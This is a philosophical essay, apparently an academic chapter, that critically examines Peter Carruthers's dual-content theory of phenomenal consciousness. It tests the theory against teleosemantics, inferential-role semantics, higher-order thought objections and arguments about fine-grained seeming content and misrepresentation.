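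Donald Davidson's 1987 Swampman story makes the problem of history more extreme. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, assembles a molecule-for-molecule copy of a human being. Suppose it is a copy of the woman in the kitchen. The copy walks in, picks up the tomato and says that it looks red. Since the copy has no ancestors, teleosemantics implies that its brain states represent nothing.

Some teleosemanticists accept this. They say that a good theory can give us reason to reject an intuition, as biology did with the intuition that whales are fish. Papineau also offers a less drastic reply, that teleosemantics is a theory of what representation is in the actual world, where everything that represents has a history of selection. An imaginary copy is therefore not a problem for the theory, just as imaginary water with a different chemical composition is not a problem for chemistry. He concedes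 that teleosemantics would be false if such a copy really existed.

Papineau can say that the copy represents nothing, because he doesn't think conscious states represent by virtue of their conscious properties. He holds that states with the same conscious properties could have represented something else, or nothing. The copy might therefore have the woman's experiences without representing a tomato. Carruthers can't say this, because he explains consciousness by content. On his account, if the copy's percepts have no content, there is nothing it is like for the copy to have them.

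The role of history in teleosemantics creates a further difficulty for Carruthers. He explains an experience's character by its narrow content, which doesn't depend on a person's actual surroundings or past, so two people with identical brains would share it. Most teleosemanticists, however, accept that physical duplicates can represent different things if their histories differ. Carruthers could adopt Papineau's reply and apply his theory only to creatures that actually exist, but he would then have to give up narrow content or explain it in some other way.

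### Pietroski's kimu

Paul Pietroski argued in 1992 that consumer benefit can assign the wrong content to a percept. He imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives one of them a brain state that red things cause, along with a liking for red things. Kimu with the mutation climb a hill every morning to see the red sunrise. The mutation spreads only because the climb takes them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn.

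On Millikan's theory, the brain state of these kimu represents an absence of snorf, because redness isn't what made their behaviour useful. Yet it seems natural to say that they see red. Pietroski points out that if someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly walk up to it. A kimu might never have seen a snorf, and might not be able to recognise one.

Millikan accepts the odd result. She distinguishes the properties a state represents from those that cause it, and asks how else a tortoise could represent something as food, since it can't see that a thing is nutritious. Papineau replies that the answer depends on how much the kimu can do with the state. If the state's only use is to trigger one way of avoiding danger, it may well represent safety. If it also helps them find apples and avoid blood, its content is the condition that secures all these ends, and that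 could be redness.

Papineau's reply fits the woman's percept, which she can use for cooking, painting, crossing the road and many other things. But it creates a problem for Carruthers, because the mindreading system is only one of the percept's consumers. If content is the condition that ensures they all achieve their ends, the percept should have one content, not two. That content might be that something is red and she is seeing it. This would be false when she looks at the white wall under the red lamp, yet her percept of the wall is supposed to represent correctly that it seems red to her.

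Carruthers could instead give the percept a separate content for each consumer, so that it represents redness for some and seeming redness for the mindreading system. But then it might also represent food for the system that controls eating, and the problem of the kimu returns. He needs a reason to treat the mindreading system differently. He could say that the woman judges "it seems red" directly from the percept, whereas she needs background knowledge to judge that a thing is edible. That may be true, but it concerns her inferences, not what evolution favoured.

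### Neander's alternative

Karen Neander agrees that functions fix content, but she appeals to the functions of the system that produces the percept. On her theory, a percept represents red if the visual system has the function of producing it in response to red. The kimu's state therefore represents red, since red things cause it and the absence of snorfs doesn't.

Her account of prey detection draws on Jörg-Peter Ewert's experiments with toads. Ewert moved cardboard shapes around a toad in a glass container and recorded how often it turned towards them. The toad turned often when a strip moved lengthwise, like a worm, but rarely when the same strip moved at right angles to its length. Some cells in the optic tectum, a visual area of the midbrain, responded most strongly to the shapes that toads treated as prey.

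A consumer theorist would say that a toad that hunts a cardboard strip has mistaken it for food. Neander thinks that the toad's visual state correctly represents something of a certain size, shape and motion, because the visual system can't respond to nutritional value and so can't have evolved to respond to it. She argues that her account fits the science of vision better, since researchers usually explain how an animal detects visible features before they explain how it identifies food. Her theory still allows for error. Frogs with damage to the thalamus try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs, and these are mistakes on any of the theories.

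Neander's theory also has an answer to Carruthers's argument about the retina. The visual system responds to the woman's retina as a means of responding to the tomato, not the other way round. According to Neander, a percept represents the thing that all the intermediate responses are a means of responding to, which here is the tomato.

Peter Schulte has extended this approach by giving a central role to perceptual constancies, such as the tomato looking the same red in different light. In a forthcoming paper listed on PhilArchive, Lance Balthazar challenges Schulte's version on the basis of colour constancy and colour chemistry. So colour may be a difficult case for input-side answers to Carruthers, but the retina argument no longer shows that an account of perceptual content must include consumers.

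If Neander is right, it is hard to see how the woman's percept could have a seeming content. Her visual system responds to red things, but it doesn't produce the percept in response to her seeing red, since she isn't seeing red until the percept exists. Some later state could have the function of responding to the percept, and that state might represent her experience, but it would be a separate vehicle, as in Armstrong's theory of inner sense.

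In reply to this kind of view, Carruthers says he needs only "some aspects" of perceptual content to depend on consumers. Causes could determine that the percept represents red, while the mindreading system determines that it also represents seeming red. The percept carries information about her experience, in that she has an experience of red whenever she has the percept. On Carruthers's view, carrying this information isn't enough for the percept to represent it, but the percept can represent it if a consumer uses it.

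This reply shows that dual-content theory is compatible with a partly input-side account of red, but it doesn't supply the history that teleosemantics requires. A function of judging one's own experiences could also belong to the mindreading system's thoughts without giving percepts a second content. Carruthers finds inferential-role semantics more plausible than teleosemantics. Inferential-role semantics doesn't require natural selection to have favoured any use of the percept, so it would avoid the objections about by-products, late content and Swampman. Carruthers would still have to explain why a judgement about experience changes the content of the percept that prompts it.

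## Can inferential role give a percept a seeming content?

With inferential-role semantics, Carruthers can base the percept's seeming content on the woman's present ability to look at the tomato and judge, without further reasoning, that it seems red. But this ability might just let her form a second thought when she has the percept, without changing what the percept represents.

### Content from use in thought

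Logical words are the easiest case. Suppose a foreign guest often puts an unfamiliar word between two sentences. He accepts each half whenever he accepts the combined sentence, and he is ready to accept the combination whenever he accepts both halves. His word almost certainly means "and". It is hard to see what more there could be to its meaning, since there is no object for "and" to name.

Colour is different, because red things exist and cause people to think about them. A theory that considered only inferences in the head would have trouble explaining why a percept is about red in particular. Ned Block dealt with this in "Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology" (1986) by giving content two factors, a state's role inside the head and its relation to things outside. "Long-arm" versions of inferential role theory count causal links with the world as part of the role itself. Carruthers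 mentions them to show that consumer semantics lets causation by red things help to determine both *red* and *seems red*.

Carruthers thinks inferential-role semantics is probably more plausible than teleosemantics, and he refers to *The Philosophy of Psychology* (1999), which he wrote with George Botterill, for the full case. Inferential-role semantics suits his commitment to narrow content. He believes that scientific psychology needs contents of this kind and that only some form of consumer semantics can plausibly explain them. His example is a person born with corneas that invert colours, whose percept of grass can have the same narrow content as the woman's percept of the tomato. Carruthers identifies that content as the one that red things normally cause in actual circumstances.

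### Which judgements count

The percept of the tomato can lead to many judgements. The woman might think that the tomato is red, that it is ripe, that the salad needs basil, or that her neighbour's plants did badly this year. If all of these helped to fix the percept's content, her guest's percept would differ in content from hers if he disagreed with her about the neighbour's plants. This follows from holism, the view that every belief a state may lead to, however remote, contributes to its content. Holism would easily give the percept a seeming content, but only because the percept's content would also reflect basil and the neighbour's plants.

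Carruthers therefore emphasises immediate connections, which don't depend on any further belief or inferential ability. Someone who thinks "P and Q" can infer P in one step, and this helps make her thought one that contains "and". She could also infer that it isn't the case that either P is false or Q is false, but that may take several steps, so it need not help fix the thought's content. He uses the same restriction to argue that a person who learns to infer heat from whiteness can still have percepts of white.

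Jerry Fodor thinks no restriction of this sort can work, and he and Ernest Lepore defended this conclusion at length in *Holism* (1992). If only some inferences fix a thought's content, something must distinguish them from inferences that merely reflect what the thinker believes about the world. W. V. Quine had argued in 1951 that nobody could draw this distinction in a principled way. Without it, it seems that either all of a thought's inferences fix its content or none do. Fodor concludes that none do, because if all of them did, two people would hardly ever share a thought, and psychology could not find laws about what people with the same beliefs tend to do.

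Immediacy is a fact about how someone's mind works and doesn't require a notion of truth by meaning, which makes it a promising answer, but it varies with practice. A logician may get from "P and Q" to the long version in a single step, and it would be odd if her training had changed what she means by "and". A greengrocer may go straight from the look of a tomato to "ripe", though Carruthers could say that she still relies on a stored belief that red tomatoes are ripe, even if she never notices it.

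This reply creates a difficulty for "seems red". On Carruthers's account, the woman knows that whenever her experience prompts "red", the judgement "seems red" is appropriate on the same grounds. That sounds like a further belief too. He could answer that she follows it as a rule and doesn't reason from it as a premise. Some transitions must work this way, since a person who needed a premise to get from "P and Q" to P would need another premise to apply the first, and so on. But long practice might turn the greengrocer's belief about ripeness into a rule as well.

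So immediacy narrows down the judgements that could fix content, but it doesn't identify the ones that do. Carruthers says he has no full theory of content, and claims only that immediate connections are particularly plausible candidates. That is reasonable as a general claim, but the case for this particular candidate depends on how closely it resembles the examples in which a judgement clearly matters to content.

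### Cold and wet

In Carruthers's main example, a woman hears a forecast that the afternoon will be cold and wet, and believes it. An hour later she looks for an umbrella and thinks "it will be wet". Her belief was already conjunctive before she drew this conclusion from it. But she can have conjunctive beliefs only because she is disposed to make inferences like this one.

He thinks the percept of the tomato works in the same way:

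| | The weather belief | The percept |
|---|---|---|
| The state | believing that it will be cold and wet | seeing the tomato |
| The judgement it can lead to | "It will be wet" | "This seems red" |
| The capacity that helps to fix its content | inferring either half of a conjunction | applying recognitional concepts of experience |
| Its content before the judgement | cold and wet | red, and seems red |
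| Why the judgement occurs | she already believed that it would be cold and wet | her percept already had the content *seems red* |

The comparison shows that a capacity can help give a state its content even when nobody is using that capacity. However, some philosophers doubt that beliefs are so closely tied to reasoning. Wimmer (2021) argues that a person can believe something without being disposed to treat it as true in her reasoning. If so, the woman might believe the forecast without being disposed to infer anything from it. Carruthers can allow for this, because he says that a *general* capacity to make such inferences partly constitutes having conjunctive beliefs. She could have that capacity even if one particular belief played no part in her reasoning.

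But a general capacity isn't enough for percepts. D.F. can presumably make many judgements about how things seem to her, since her colour vision is fairly good. According to Carruthers, the percept that guides her hand to the slot is still unconscious, because it isn't available to her mindreading system. So he needs each percept to be available to that system, whereas for beliefs he relies on what the thinker can do in general.

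The two judgements in the table also differ in whether they are part of the content they are drawn from. "It will be wet" is part of what the woman already believes, so it must be true if her belief is true. "This seems red" is not part of "this is red", since the tomato is red at night even when nobody can see it. The weather inference therefore draws on part of a content that everyone agrees the belief has, whereas Carruthers is trying to establish that the percept has a seeming content at all.

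Carruthers himself points out that the meaning of "and" involves both inferring the halves from a conjunction and being ready to believe the conjunction when one believes both halves. The percept's content *red* has a comparable input side, because red surfaces cause the percept. But *seems red* has no separate input, since the woman doesn't first have an experience of red and then form the percept in response. Carruthers could reply that red surfaces are the input for both contents, because *seems red* is a seeming of red. This would explain why the second content is about red and not green, but not why there is a second content.

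### "A sees B" at two and at four

Carruthers wants an example that assumes nothing about consciousness and in which a change in a consumer clearly changes a content. He takes it from the development of mindreading. Suppose a child has a mental sentence, *a sees b*, which she uses when she thinks that someone sees something. The same sort of event, such as her father looking at the tomato, triggers it when she is two and when she is four.

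To illustrate how young children think about seeing, he cites experiments that Taylor published in 1988. Taylor covered most of a picture of an elephant, so that only part of a toenail showed, and asked children what it was. They guessed wrong. Then she uncovered the picture, covered it again, and asked what someone who had been out of the room would see in it. The younger children said "an elephant", as though seeing part of the toenail were enough to recognize the animal.

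Carruthers therefore suggests that *a sees b* means something like "A is in visual contact with B" to the two-year-old. To the four-year-old it means that A is in a subjective state that results from this contact and represents only the visible aspects of B. This new meaning includes the old one. The four-year-old's thought has the richer content if she could draw conclusions about what her father might be missing, even if she doesn't. Only her mindreading system has changed, so the change in content must come from that system.

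In Andrew Woodfield's alternative account of this development, *a sees b* has its full adult meaning throughout, and the two-year-old just lacks many beliefs about seeing. People often learn about a thing without changing what they mean by its name. The woman might be surprised to learn that a tomato is botanically a berry, but she was already thinking about tomatoes before she learned this.

Carruthers replies that anyone who takes Woodfield's view has given up consumer semantics and must base content on covariation, with all its problems. This seems wrong, because a consumer theorist could say that a few simple inferences fix the meaning of *a sees b*, such as a child's inference that her father knows the tomato is there if he can see it. Everything she learns later would then add to her beliefs without changing the meaning. Carruthers's own emphasis on immediate inferences makes this option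 attractive, because getting from "he sees the picture" to "he may not know that it shows an elephant" takes a good deal of theory.

Carruthers also argues from the practice of developmental psychologists, who describe children as acquiring new concepts and look for laws relating the contents of children's beliefs at each stage. If a mature science distinguishes contents in this way, he says, then that is how contents really differ. This argument is stronger, since a psychologist who attributed the same thought to both children would still need to explain why they reason so differently. But she could do so by listing their beliefs about seeing. The elephant experiment would have the same result under either description, so Carruthers needs to show that psychologists can state better laws in terms of changed meanings.

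Even if Carruthers is right about *a sees b*, that example differs from the percept of the tomato in two ways. First, the child's mindreading system builds the thought *a sees b*, whereas it receives the percept from the visual system. Second, the child's thought was about seeing from the start, so she comes to understand the same subject better, whereas the percept was about a tomato and Carruthers wants it to become about an experience as well. A closer parallel would be the child's thought "I see the tomato", which could become richer between the ages of two and four while her percept stayed the same.

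The example also raises the question of when the second content would arrive. Children's understanding of seeing probably grows gradually, and if content depends on inference, seeming content might too. Yet consciousness seems to be all or nothing. Carruthers admits that he can't say when in this development phenomenal consciousness would begin, or whether it could come in degrees. He thinks most rival theories have a similar problem, because a creature can also meet their conditions to varying degrees.

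### Does the percept mean what it prompts?

A theory on which a state represents itself faces a well-known difficulty. Kriegel (2007), in *The Same-Order Monitoring Theory of Consciousness*, explains that naturalistic accounts of representation require a causal relation between a representation and what it represents, and that no state can stand in such a relation to itself. He counts Carruthers's dual-content view among theories on which a conscious state and the representation of it are connected by more than chance. If content can depend on what a state causes, the difficulty may not arise for Carruthers, since the percept certainly causes judgements about the woman's experience. Consumer semantics is therefore the right kind of theory for him to use, but it is still an open question whether causing those judgements gives the percept their content.

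There are two obvious ways to explain "this seems red" without a second content. Brian Loar was inclined to say that the experience causes the judgement directly, with no other mental state in between. Fred Dretske held that the woman recognises the colour and thinks about her experience by way of the colour, as "my experience of this red". The percept is then a kind of evidence for her, because she can tell which experience she is having from what the percept represents.

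Carruthers objects that, on Loar's account, a person would judge her experiences blindly. When she thinks "here is this type of experience again", she does so because she is aware of the experience. Against Dretske, he argues that a concept of the form "my experience of this red" includes the ideas of experience and redness. Yet she can coherently think that this state might not have been an experience, or might not have been of red.

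Neither objection is decisive. Loar can say that the woman doesn't judge blindly, because she is looking at a red tomato. Carruthers accepts that when she tries to attend to her experience she finds only the redness, so she might base her judgement on awareness of red alone. As for Dretske, Carruthers also starts from the concept with the built-in connections. He says that people first acquire *seems red*, which they understand by its relation to red, and later drop the connection. A follower of Dretske could borrow this explanation and say that a person can stop thinking of the tomato once she has used it to identify her experience.

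The issue is clearer with belief. Suppose the woman believes that it will be wet. If someone asks her whether she believes this, she can think about the weather and answer "yes" without examining her mind. Alex Byrne has defended a rule of this kind for knowing one's own beliefs: if P, one should believe that one believes P. A person can hardly go wrong by following it, because in concluding that P she comes to believe P.

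The woman's belief that it will be wet puts her in a position to judge, immediately and on the same grounds, "I believe that it will be wet". Few people would conclude that her belief about the weather also means that she believes it will be wet. It seems much better to say that she has one belief about the weather and can form another about herself. Otherwise that belief about the weather would be partly about her, while her neighbour's belief that it will be wet would be partly about him. Her belief would also still be half right if the sun shone all afternoon, because she did believe that it would be wet.

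Carruthers could accept the extra content and deny that it is a problem for his theory. Beliefs don't have analog content, so a belief with two contents would still not be phenomenally conscious on his theory. But then having a second content would be much more ordinary than he suggests, and a state's ability to lead to a judgement about itself would hardly be good evidence that the state has a second content.

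He could also deny that the two cases are alike. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argued that people know their own beliefs by interpreting themselves, much as they interpret others, without the direct access they have to their percepts. This would remove the parallel in actual people, but we can still imagine a person whose mindreading system did have direct access to her beliefs, and it is no more natural to say of her that all her beliefs about the weather are also about her.

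Another difference is that the woman can still judge "it seems red" after she learns about the red lamp and gives up the judgement "it is red", whereas she can't still believe that it will be wet after she stops thinking so. But this difference gives Carruthers little support, because pain resembles belief in this respect. She would not withdraw "my thumb hurts" and keep "I feel pain in my thumb", yet he holds that her percept of the pain has a second content.

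Perhaps his best answer is that she *recognises* her experiences, whereas she reports her beliefs by stating their content with "I believe" in front. But on his own account, purely recognitional concepts such as "this experience" develop only once seeming content exists. That content has to arise earlier, when the woman gets "seems red" from "red" by adding "seems", and at that point the two cases look very much the same.

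The second content is also odd in that it never seems to be false. Carruthers presents this as an advantage over the theory of inner sense. A separate inner sense ought to break down occasionally, so that someone sees a surface as red while her experience seems orange to her, and this doesn't appear to happen. On his theory it can't happen, because the second content depends entirely on the first. This favours his theory if there is a second content. But we usually say that a state represents something because we need to distinguish getting it right from getting it wrong, as with the frog that snaps at dirt. A content that is never false is possible, since some thoughts, such as "I am here", are true whenever anyone thinks them. However, if the second content is never false, Carruthers can't support his claim that it exists by pointing to a mistake that only a second content would explain.

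### Opium and the dormitive virtue

Even if a disposition to judge can give a percept a second content, using that content to explain consciousness may be circular. David Robb objected in 1998 that when someone thinks "what a vivid experience!", she does so because her experience is already vivid. Carruthers seems to have this backwards, since he explains the feel of the experience by the thoughts it could lead to.

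Carruthers answers that both directions of explanation are correct, as in the weather example. The woman came to believe it would be wet because she already believed it would be cold and wet. In general, though, people can have beliefs of that kind only because they can make such inferences. Similarly, a particular thought about an experience can occur because the experience has a certain seeming content, even though experiences have such contents only because people can have thoughts of that sort.

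Carruthers recognises that this explanation can sound like that of the doctor in Molière's play, who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a dormitive virtue, meaning a power to put people to sleep. He replies that such explanations are sometimes perfectly good. If someone falls asleep at dinner, learning that there was a sleeping drug in her glass is informative, because she might instead have fallen asleep from boredom with another guest. The explanation is empty only when someone asks why opium makes people sleep, because that person wants to know how the drug works.

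He adds that a seeming content involves more than a power to produce a certain judgement. A drink need only tend to cause sleep to be soporific, but a percept with the analog content *seems red* must also represent red and normally be caused by red things. Because the content is analog, it could support an unlimited number of different judgements about experience.

Carruthers concedes that his account can't explain, and isn't meant to explain, why people make judgements about their experiences at all. The seeming contents of their percepts can't explain these judgements, because a percept has a seeming content partly in virtue of leading to them. He admits that people who believe in qualia, in the sense of intrinsic properties of experience that don't represent anything, have an advantage here. They can say that we make these judgements because we are aware of the qualia. He thinks there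 are no such properties, so the advantage doesn't persuade him.

This reply answers the charge of circularity, because a general account of how a mindreading system processes percepts could explain why the judgements occur, just as chemistry explains what opium does. But the weather case differs in another way. We need the woman's conjunctive belief to explain why she concluded that it would be wet, because believing only that it would be cold would have given her no reason to. We can explain her judgement that the tomato seems red by saying that her percept represented red and that her mindreading system can turn such a percept into a judgement about how things seem. A percept with only world content would lead her to the same judgement. So Carruthers can consistently say that seeming content causes the judgement, but the judgement doesn't give us a reason to believe in seeming content.

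### Being disposed to be aware

David Rosenthal has a more direct objection to any dispositional theory. He starts from the transitivity principle, that a mental state is conscious only if its subject is in some suitable way aware of being in it. If the woman were in pain but completely unaware of it, Rosenthal would not call her pain conscious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 2004 remark that a person disposed to have a thought about something is "only potentially conscious of it". Josh Weisberg and Rosenthal (2025) argue in *Higher-order theories of consciousness* that being disposed to see something doesn't mean that one sees it, so it is hard to understand why being disposed to be aware of a state should make one aware of it.

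They also ask which dispositions are supposed to matter. A reader who hasn't been thinking about her left foot can feel it as soon as someone mentions it. If the feeling wasn't conscious before, she was still disposed to become aware of it. Carruthers can reply that the percept of her foot either was already in store C, in which case it was conscious at the edge of her attention, or entered C only when someone mentioned the foot. In the second case she was disposed to have a percept become available, which is not the same as having an available percept. This distinction is clear, but it would be more useful if we could find out what is in C at a given moment without asking the person, since asking may put a percept there.

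Carruthers preferred dispositions partly because an actual thought about every detail of the kitchen would take up an enormous amount of mental capacity. Weisberg and Rosenthal doubt that the burden would be so great. People can take in many things as a group, as when someone is aware of a dense grove of trees at the edge of her vision without making out their colours and shapes. People also overestimate how much they see in detail at any one time. If so, a few actual thoughts with fairly general contents might be enough, and Carruthers would have less reason to prefer dispositions.

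The comparison with seeing, however, misses what is distinctive about Carruthers's view. He claims that the woman's percept already represents her experience, and that the thoughts she might later have about it only help to explain how the percept comes to do so. In Kriegel's version of the usual argument from the transitivity principle, awareness of a state has to involve a representation of it, and Carruthers can say that the percept provides one. Rosenthal's objection therefore succeeds against a theory that offers only dispositions, but it succeeds against Carruthers only if the dispositions fail to produce a second content. Carruthers would also have to show that representing the experience in this way is enough for awareness, since a person can represent her own repressed anger because a therapist told her about it, while the anger remains unconscious.

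David Jehle and Uriah Kriegel made a different objection to dual-content theory in *An Argument Against Dispositionalist HOT Theory* (2006), where HOT stands for higher-order thought. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they argued that it has the same fault as the first-order theories it was meant to replace, because it explains the difference between conscious and unconscious states "purely in terms of the functional roles of those states". Carruthers had asked Tye why a percept should start to feel like something just because it can now influence belief and planning. Jehle and Kriegel can ask Carruthers the same question about a percept that can now influence judgements about experience.

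Carruthers answers that the new role gives the percept a new content, and that this content explains the feel. But a first-order theorist who accepts consumer semantics can similarly say that the feel comes from a richer content about the world, since a percept that informs belief and planning has more consumers than one that only guides a hand, and so may well represent the world differently. Carruthers would then have to argue that only a content about experience could explain the feel. His *In Defence of First-Order Representationalism* (2017), however, defends first-order theories against the criticisms he made of them in 2000 and 2005.

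## Is the seeming content perceptual, or only a thought about perception?

To explain how the tomato's exact shade looks to the woman, seeming content has to be as fine-grained as that shade. The content *seems red* alone would leave out the difference she can see between this tomato and its slightly more orange neighbour. But her percept is supposed to get its seeming content from the mindreading system, which works with concepts, and concepts are coarser than perception. Perhaps she has only a percept of the shade and a readiness to think, in rough terms, about how it looks.

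Carruthers holds that seeming content is perceptual. In 1999, Browne accused him of secretly believing in higher-order experiences, which are perception-like representations of one's own percepts. Carruthers agreed that in one sense he does. He denies only that such experiences need an inner scanner or a vehicle of their own.

### Why a thought might not be enough

*Phenomenal concepts and higher-order experiences* gives two reasons to think that people are aware of their experiences in a perception-like way. One is that when the woman judges "here is this experience again", she notices more detail in the experience than her concepts capture, as she does when she judges a colour.

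The other reason is that the woman can tell on reflection that what she calls "this" is an experience, just as someone who can recognise both red and colour in general can tell on reflection that anything red is coloured. If a mechanism in her brain simply produced the thought "this again" whenever a certain percept occurred, she would have to work out that "this" was an experience, perhaps by reasoning that she had just used the kind of concept that applies to experiences. People don't seem to do this.

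The second reason is weaker, because the idea of experience might be part of her concept. David Papineau suggested in 2002 that people form such concepts by putting something like "the experience:" in front of a concept such as *red*. The woman would then know that she was thinking about an experience without perceiving it in any special way. Carruthers objects, as he does to Dretske, that this would tie the concept to red. Papineau could give the same reply that a follower of Dretske could give.

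The detail she notices is better evidence, but it may belong to the colour. Carruthers makes this point against Scott Sturgeon, who tries to explain judgements about experience without higher-order experiences. If the percept represents only red, Carruthers says, then "all the fineness of grain in its content has to do with redness". The woman finds only redness when she attends to her experience, so she can't tell from this whether the detail belongs to one content or two. Carruthers therefore has to show how a fine-grained seeming content could arise from a small stock of concepts.

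### A thousand shades and twelve concepts

Suppose the woman can tell 1,000 shades apart but has only 12 concepts of how colours look. Each concept fits one shade exactly, and she stretches it to cover similar shades. The other 988 shades, including shade 413, have no concept of their own. What gives her percept of shade 413 the content *seems 413*?

Carruthers thinks that a general grasp of subjectivity and a few recognitional concepts in each sense are enough, even for shades that none of those concepts fits.

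The judgement that her percept most readily prompts can't explain this. Shades 413 and 414 both lead her to judge "it seems scarlet". If that judgement determined the seeming content, both percepts would have the same seeming content, and she would have only a dozen such contents for a thousand visibly different shades.

Forming new recognitional concepts wouldn't solve the problem either. To have a recognitional concept of a shade, she must be able to recognise its look when she sees it again, and an hour later she may be unable to tell shade 413 from shade 414. She could learn a few more concepts, but not one for every shade.

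Comparisons are more promising. If she sees shade 413 next to 414, she can think "this seems different from that", a kind of thought Carruthers mentions. This takes only a general concept of seeming and some attention, and she could make the same judgement about any of the 499,500 pairs among a thousand shades. However, the content of such a thought is only that two looks differ. What "this" and "that" refer to depends on the percepts she is attending to, so the fine detail comes from the percepts and not from the mindreading system.

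That may be all Carruthers needs. Suppose a paint chart has 1,000 patches but names only 12 of them. A customer who understands that the patches are samples can order an unnamed paint by pointing to its patch. Her general understanding lets her use every patch as a sample, and each patch's colour determines which paint it stands for. Similarly, the mindreading system might contribute *seems* while the percept's world content contributes the exact shade. The percept could then represent *seems 413* even though the woman has no concept of 413.

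This is also the best way to understand Carruthers's comparison with concepts of surfaces. A few such concepts are supposed to make all the woman's visual states represent outer objects. She needn't treat 413 and 414 differently for this to work. Her actions and thoughts determine that her percepts are about surfaces, and each percept's covariation with a colour determines which colour it represents.

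But the cases differ in two ways. First, the woman's behaviour helps determine whether her percepts represent the surface or the retina, whereas the mindreading system is supposed to add a content and leave the old one in place. Second, the surface and the retina are distinct from the percept, so it is a substantial fact that the percept covaries with them. But her experience of 413 just is her percept of 413, and everything covaries with itself. The comparison makes it plausible that a few concepts can affect a thousand percepts at once, but it doesn't show that they can add a content to any of them.

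If *seems* and the shade are enough, it is also unclear why Carruthers requires some recognitional concepts for each sense, since one general concept of seeming should work for sight, hearing and touch. He might require them because they show that the mindreading system can use the output of a particular sense.

### Pérez's objection

Pérez objected in 2008 that Carruthers's second content is very strange. First-order theorists take the content of an experience to be entirely nonconceptual. Seeming content is about a mental state, so she thinks it should be conceptual. A conscious percept would then be both conceptual and nonconceptual, and she says Carruthers must explain how this is possible. She defends Tye's view that awareness of one's own experience always uses ordinary concepts and is therefore coarse. Pérez says she can be aware of having a stabbing stomach ache, but not of experiencing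 the specific shade red29.

One vehicle can have two contents of different kinds without contradiction. A contradiction would arise if a single content were both conceptual and nonconceptual. Seeming content may appear to be both, because it depends on concepts yet is as detailed as perception.

The best reply is that a content can depend on concepts without being made of them. The customer needs a concept of paint to use the patch as a sample, but the patch shows a shade more exactly than any of her concepts could. Seeming content might depend on the concept *seems* in the same way. *Phenomenal concepts and higher-order experiences*, which appeared five years before Pérez's article, allows that perceptual contents might be both fine-grained and "imbued with concepts".

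This reply requires Carruthers to stop describing both contents as "analog / non-conceptual", as he does in *HOP over FOR, HOT theory*. By his own definition, a content is nonconceptual only if it exists independently of the subject's concepts, and seeming content doesn't. He should call seeming content analog but not nonconceptual, which would not weaken his argument.

Pérez also presents him with a choice. If the higher-order states are just thoughts about the outputs of perception, then he and Tye describe the same mental architecture and disagree mainly about which part of it to call the experience. If they are perceptual, the disagreement is real, but he has to explain what they are. The paint chart helps him do this by showing how a content could be fine-grained and still depend on a general concept. But a follower of Tye can accept this and still say that the percept represents only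 shade 413, and that the mindreading system adds *seems* when the woman thinks about how the wall looks. On both accounts, the shade comes from perception and *seems* comes from the mindreading system, so we can't tell from the fineness of her experience whether *seems* is already in the percept or only in the thought.

### Seeing red while it seems orange

Carruthers takes from Sturgeon the argument that an inner sense ought sometimes to malfunction. If the woman's inner sense represented her percept of red as an experience of orange, she would be inclined to judge both "it is red" and "it seems orange to me". She would make the first judgement directly from her percept, without relying on knowledge of the lighting or the usual colour of tomatoes.

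The inner sense might even represent an experience that didn't exist, just as the eyes and brain can produce a hallucination. The woman would then judge that she saw nothing coloured and that she had an experience that seemed orange. Carruthers thinks this combination is barely coherent, and that nothing like either case ever seems to happen.

Picciuto (2011), in *Addressing Higher-Order Misrepresentation with Quotational Thought*, reports Lycan's reply that such errors are possible but may be very rare. They would also be hard to notice. If the woman said the tomato was red but seemed orange to her, her guest would probably assume she knew about the lighting, and she might assume so too.

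People sometimes seem to make mistakes about their own experiences. Picciuto mentions a patient who is anxiously awaiting the dentist's drill and mistakes a tickle for a pain, and someone who expects cola, sips orange juice and finds it unpleasant. He argues that these are errors in first-order perception, which wrong expectations influence before the state becomes conscious. Carruthers could accept this or say that the patient simply misjudges what he feels. On either account, no percept would have two conflicting contents.

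Carruthers's other argument against inner sense is that it would add features of its own, or "excess content" as he calls it, to experience. He assumes the inner scanner would have to detect the physical events in the brain that make up an experience and work out from them what the experience was like.

This is less convincing, because an inner sense might not have to work this way. Carruthers's own mindreading system receives the percept and uses its content without examining the physical events in the brain. An inner sense could also receive the percept, copy its content and mark the copy as an experience, adding nothing of its own. But the copying could still go wrong, so the argument from malfunction would remain.

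On dual-content theory, a single percept carries both contents and the seeming content depends on the world content, so there is nothing to copy. But consumer semantics alone doesn't guarantee that the two contents will match. Imagine a woman whose percepts of red lead her to say "it is red" and, just as directly, "it seems orange". If her judgements about experience determine the seeming content, her percept of a tomato appears to represent both red and *seems orange*.

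Carruthers can answer that she isn't judging that it seems orange. Part of having the concept *seems red* is being ready to apply it whenever experience prompts the judgement "red". She uses the words "seems orange" in this way, so she means that the tomato seems red. If she used them this way only once, her judgement would be false, but her percept would still have the content *seems red*.

So the two contents can't disagree, but this is because of what it takes to have the concept *seems red*. That gives Carruthers an advantage over inner sense theory, since his account has no scanner whose reliability he must explain. He gains no advantage over Tye or Dretske, because a percept with only world content has no second content to disagree with the first.

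### Can a seeming content be false?

If the two contents must always match, seeming content may not be representation at all, because many theories require that a representation could be wrong. Pérez reports that Tye counts experiences as representing things because they can misrepresent. Picciuto says that any representational system with a naturalistic explanation can malfunction, and uses this against theories on which one state represents another.

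If the woman's percept represents that she is having an experience of shade 413, this content could be false only if she had the percept without the experience. That is impossible, because the experience is the percept. If she looks at a white wall under a red lamp, the percept misrepresents the wall but correctly represents how it seems. If she hallucinates a wall, the percept still correctly represents how things seem. If she misjudges how the wall seems to her, the mistake is in her judgement.

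One defence again uses the thought "I am here", which is never false but still represents something, because *I* and *here* also occur in thoughts that can be false, such as "I left my keys here". The concept *seems* can also occur in a false thought, as when the woman wrongly thinks that the wall seems red to her guest. But none of her percepts represents how things seem to the guest. If *seems* occurs in percepts at all, it occurs only in percepts that are right about how things seem. So the defence works only if *seems* in the percept gets its meaning from *seems* in thought, which makes seeming content look more like part of a thought.

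The answer also depends on which kind of consumer semantics is true. According to teleosemantics, a representation's content is a condition that secures a consumer's success and that might not hold. The condition that the woman is having this experience always holds when she has the percept, so it isn't a good candidate for the percept's content. Inferential-role semantics doesn't define content by the possibility of error, so it could allow a seeming content that is always true, as long as the percept leads to the right judgements. On this point, inferential-role semantics suits Carruthers much better.

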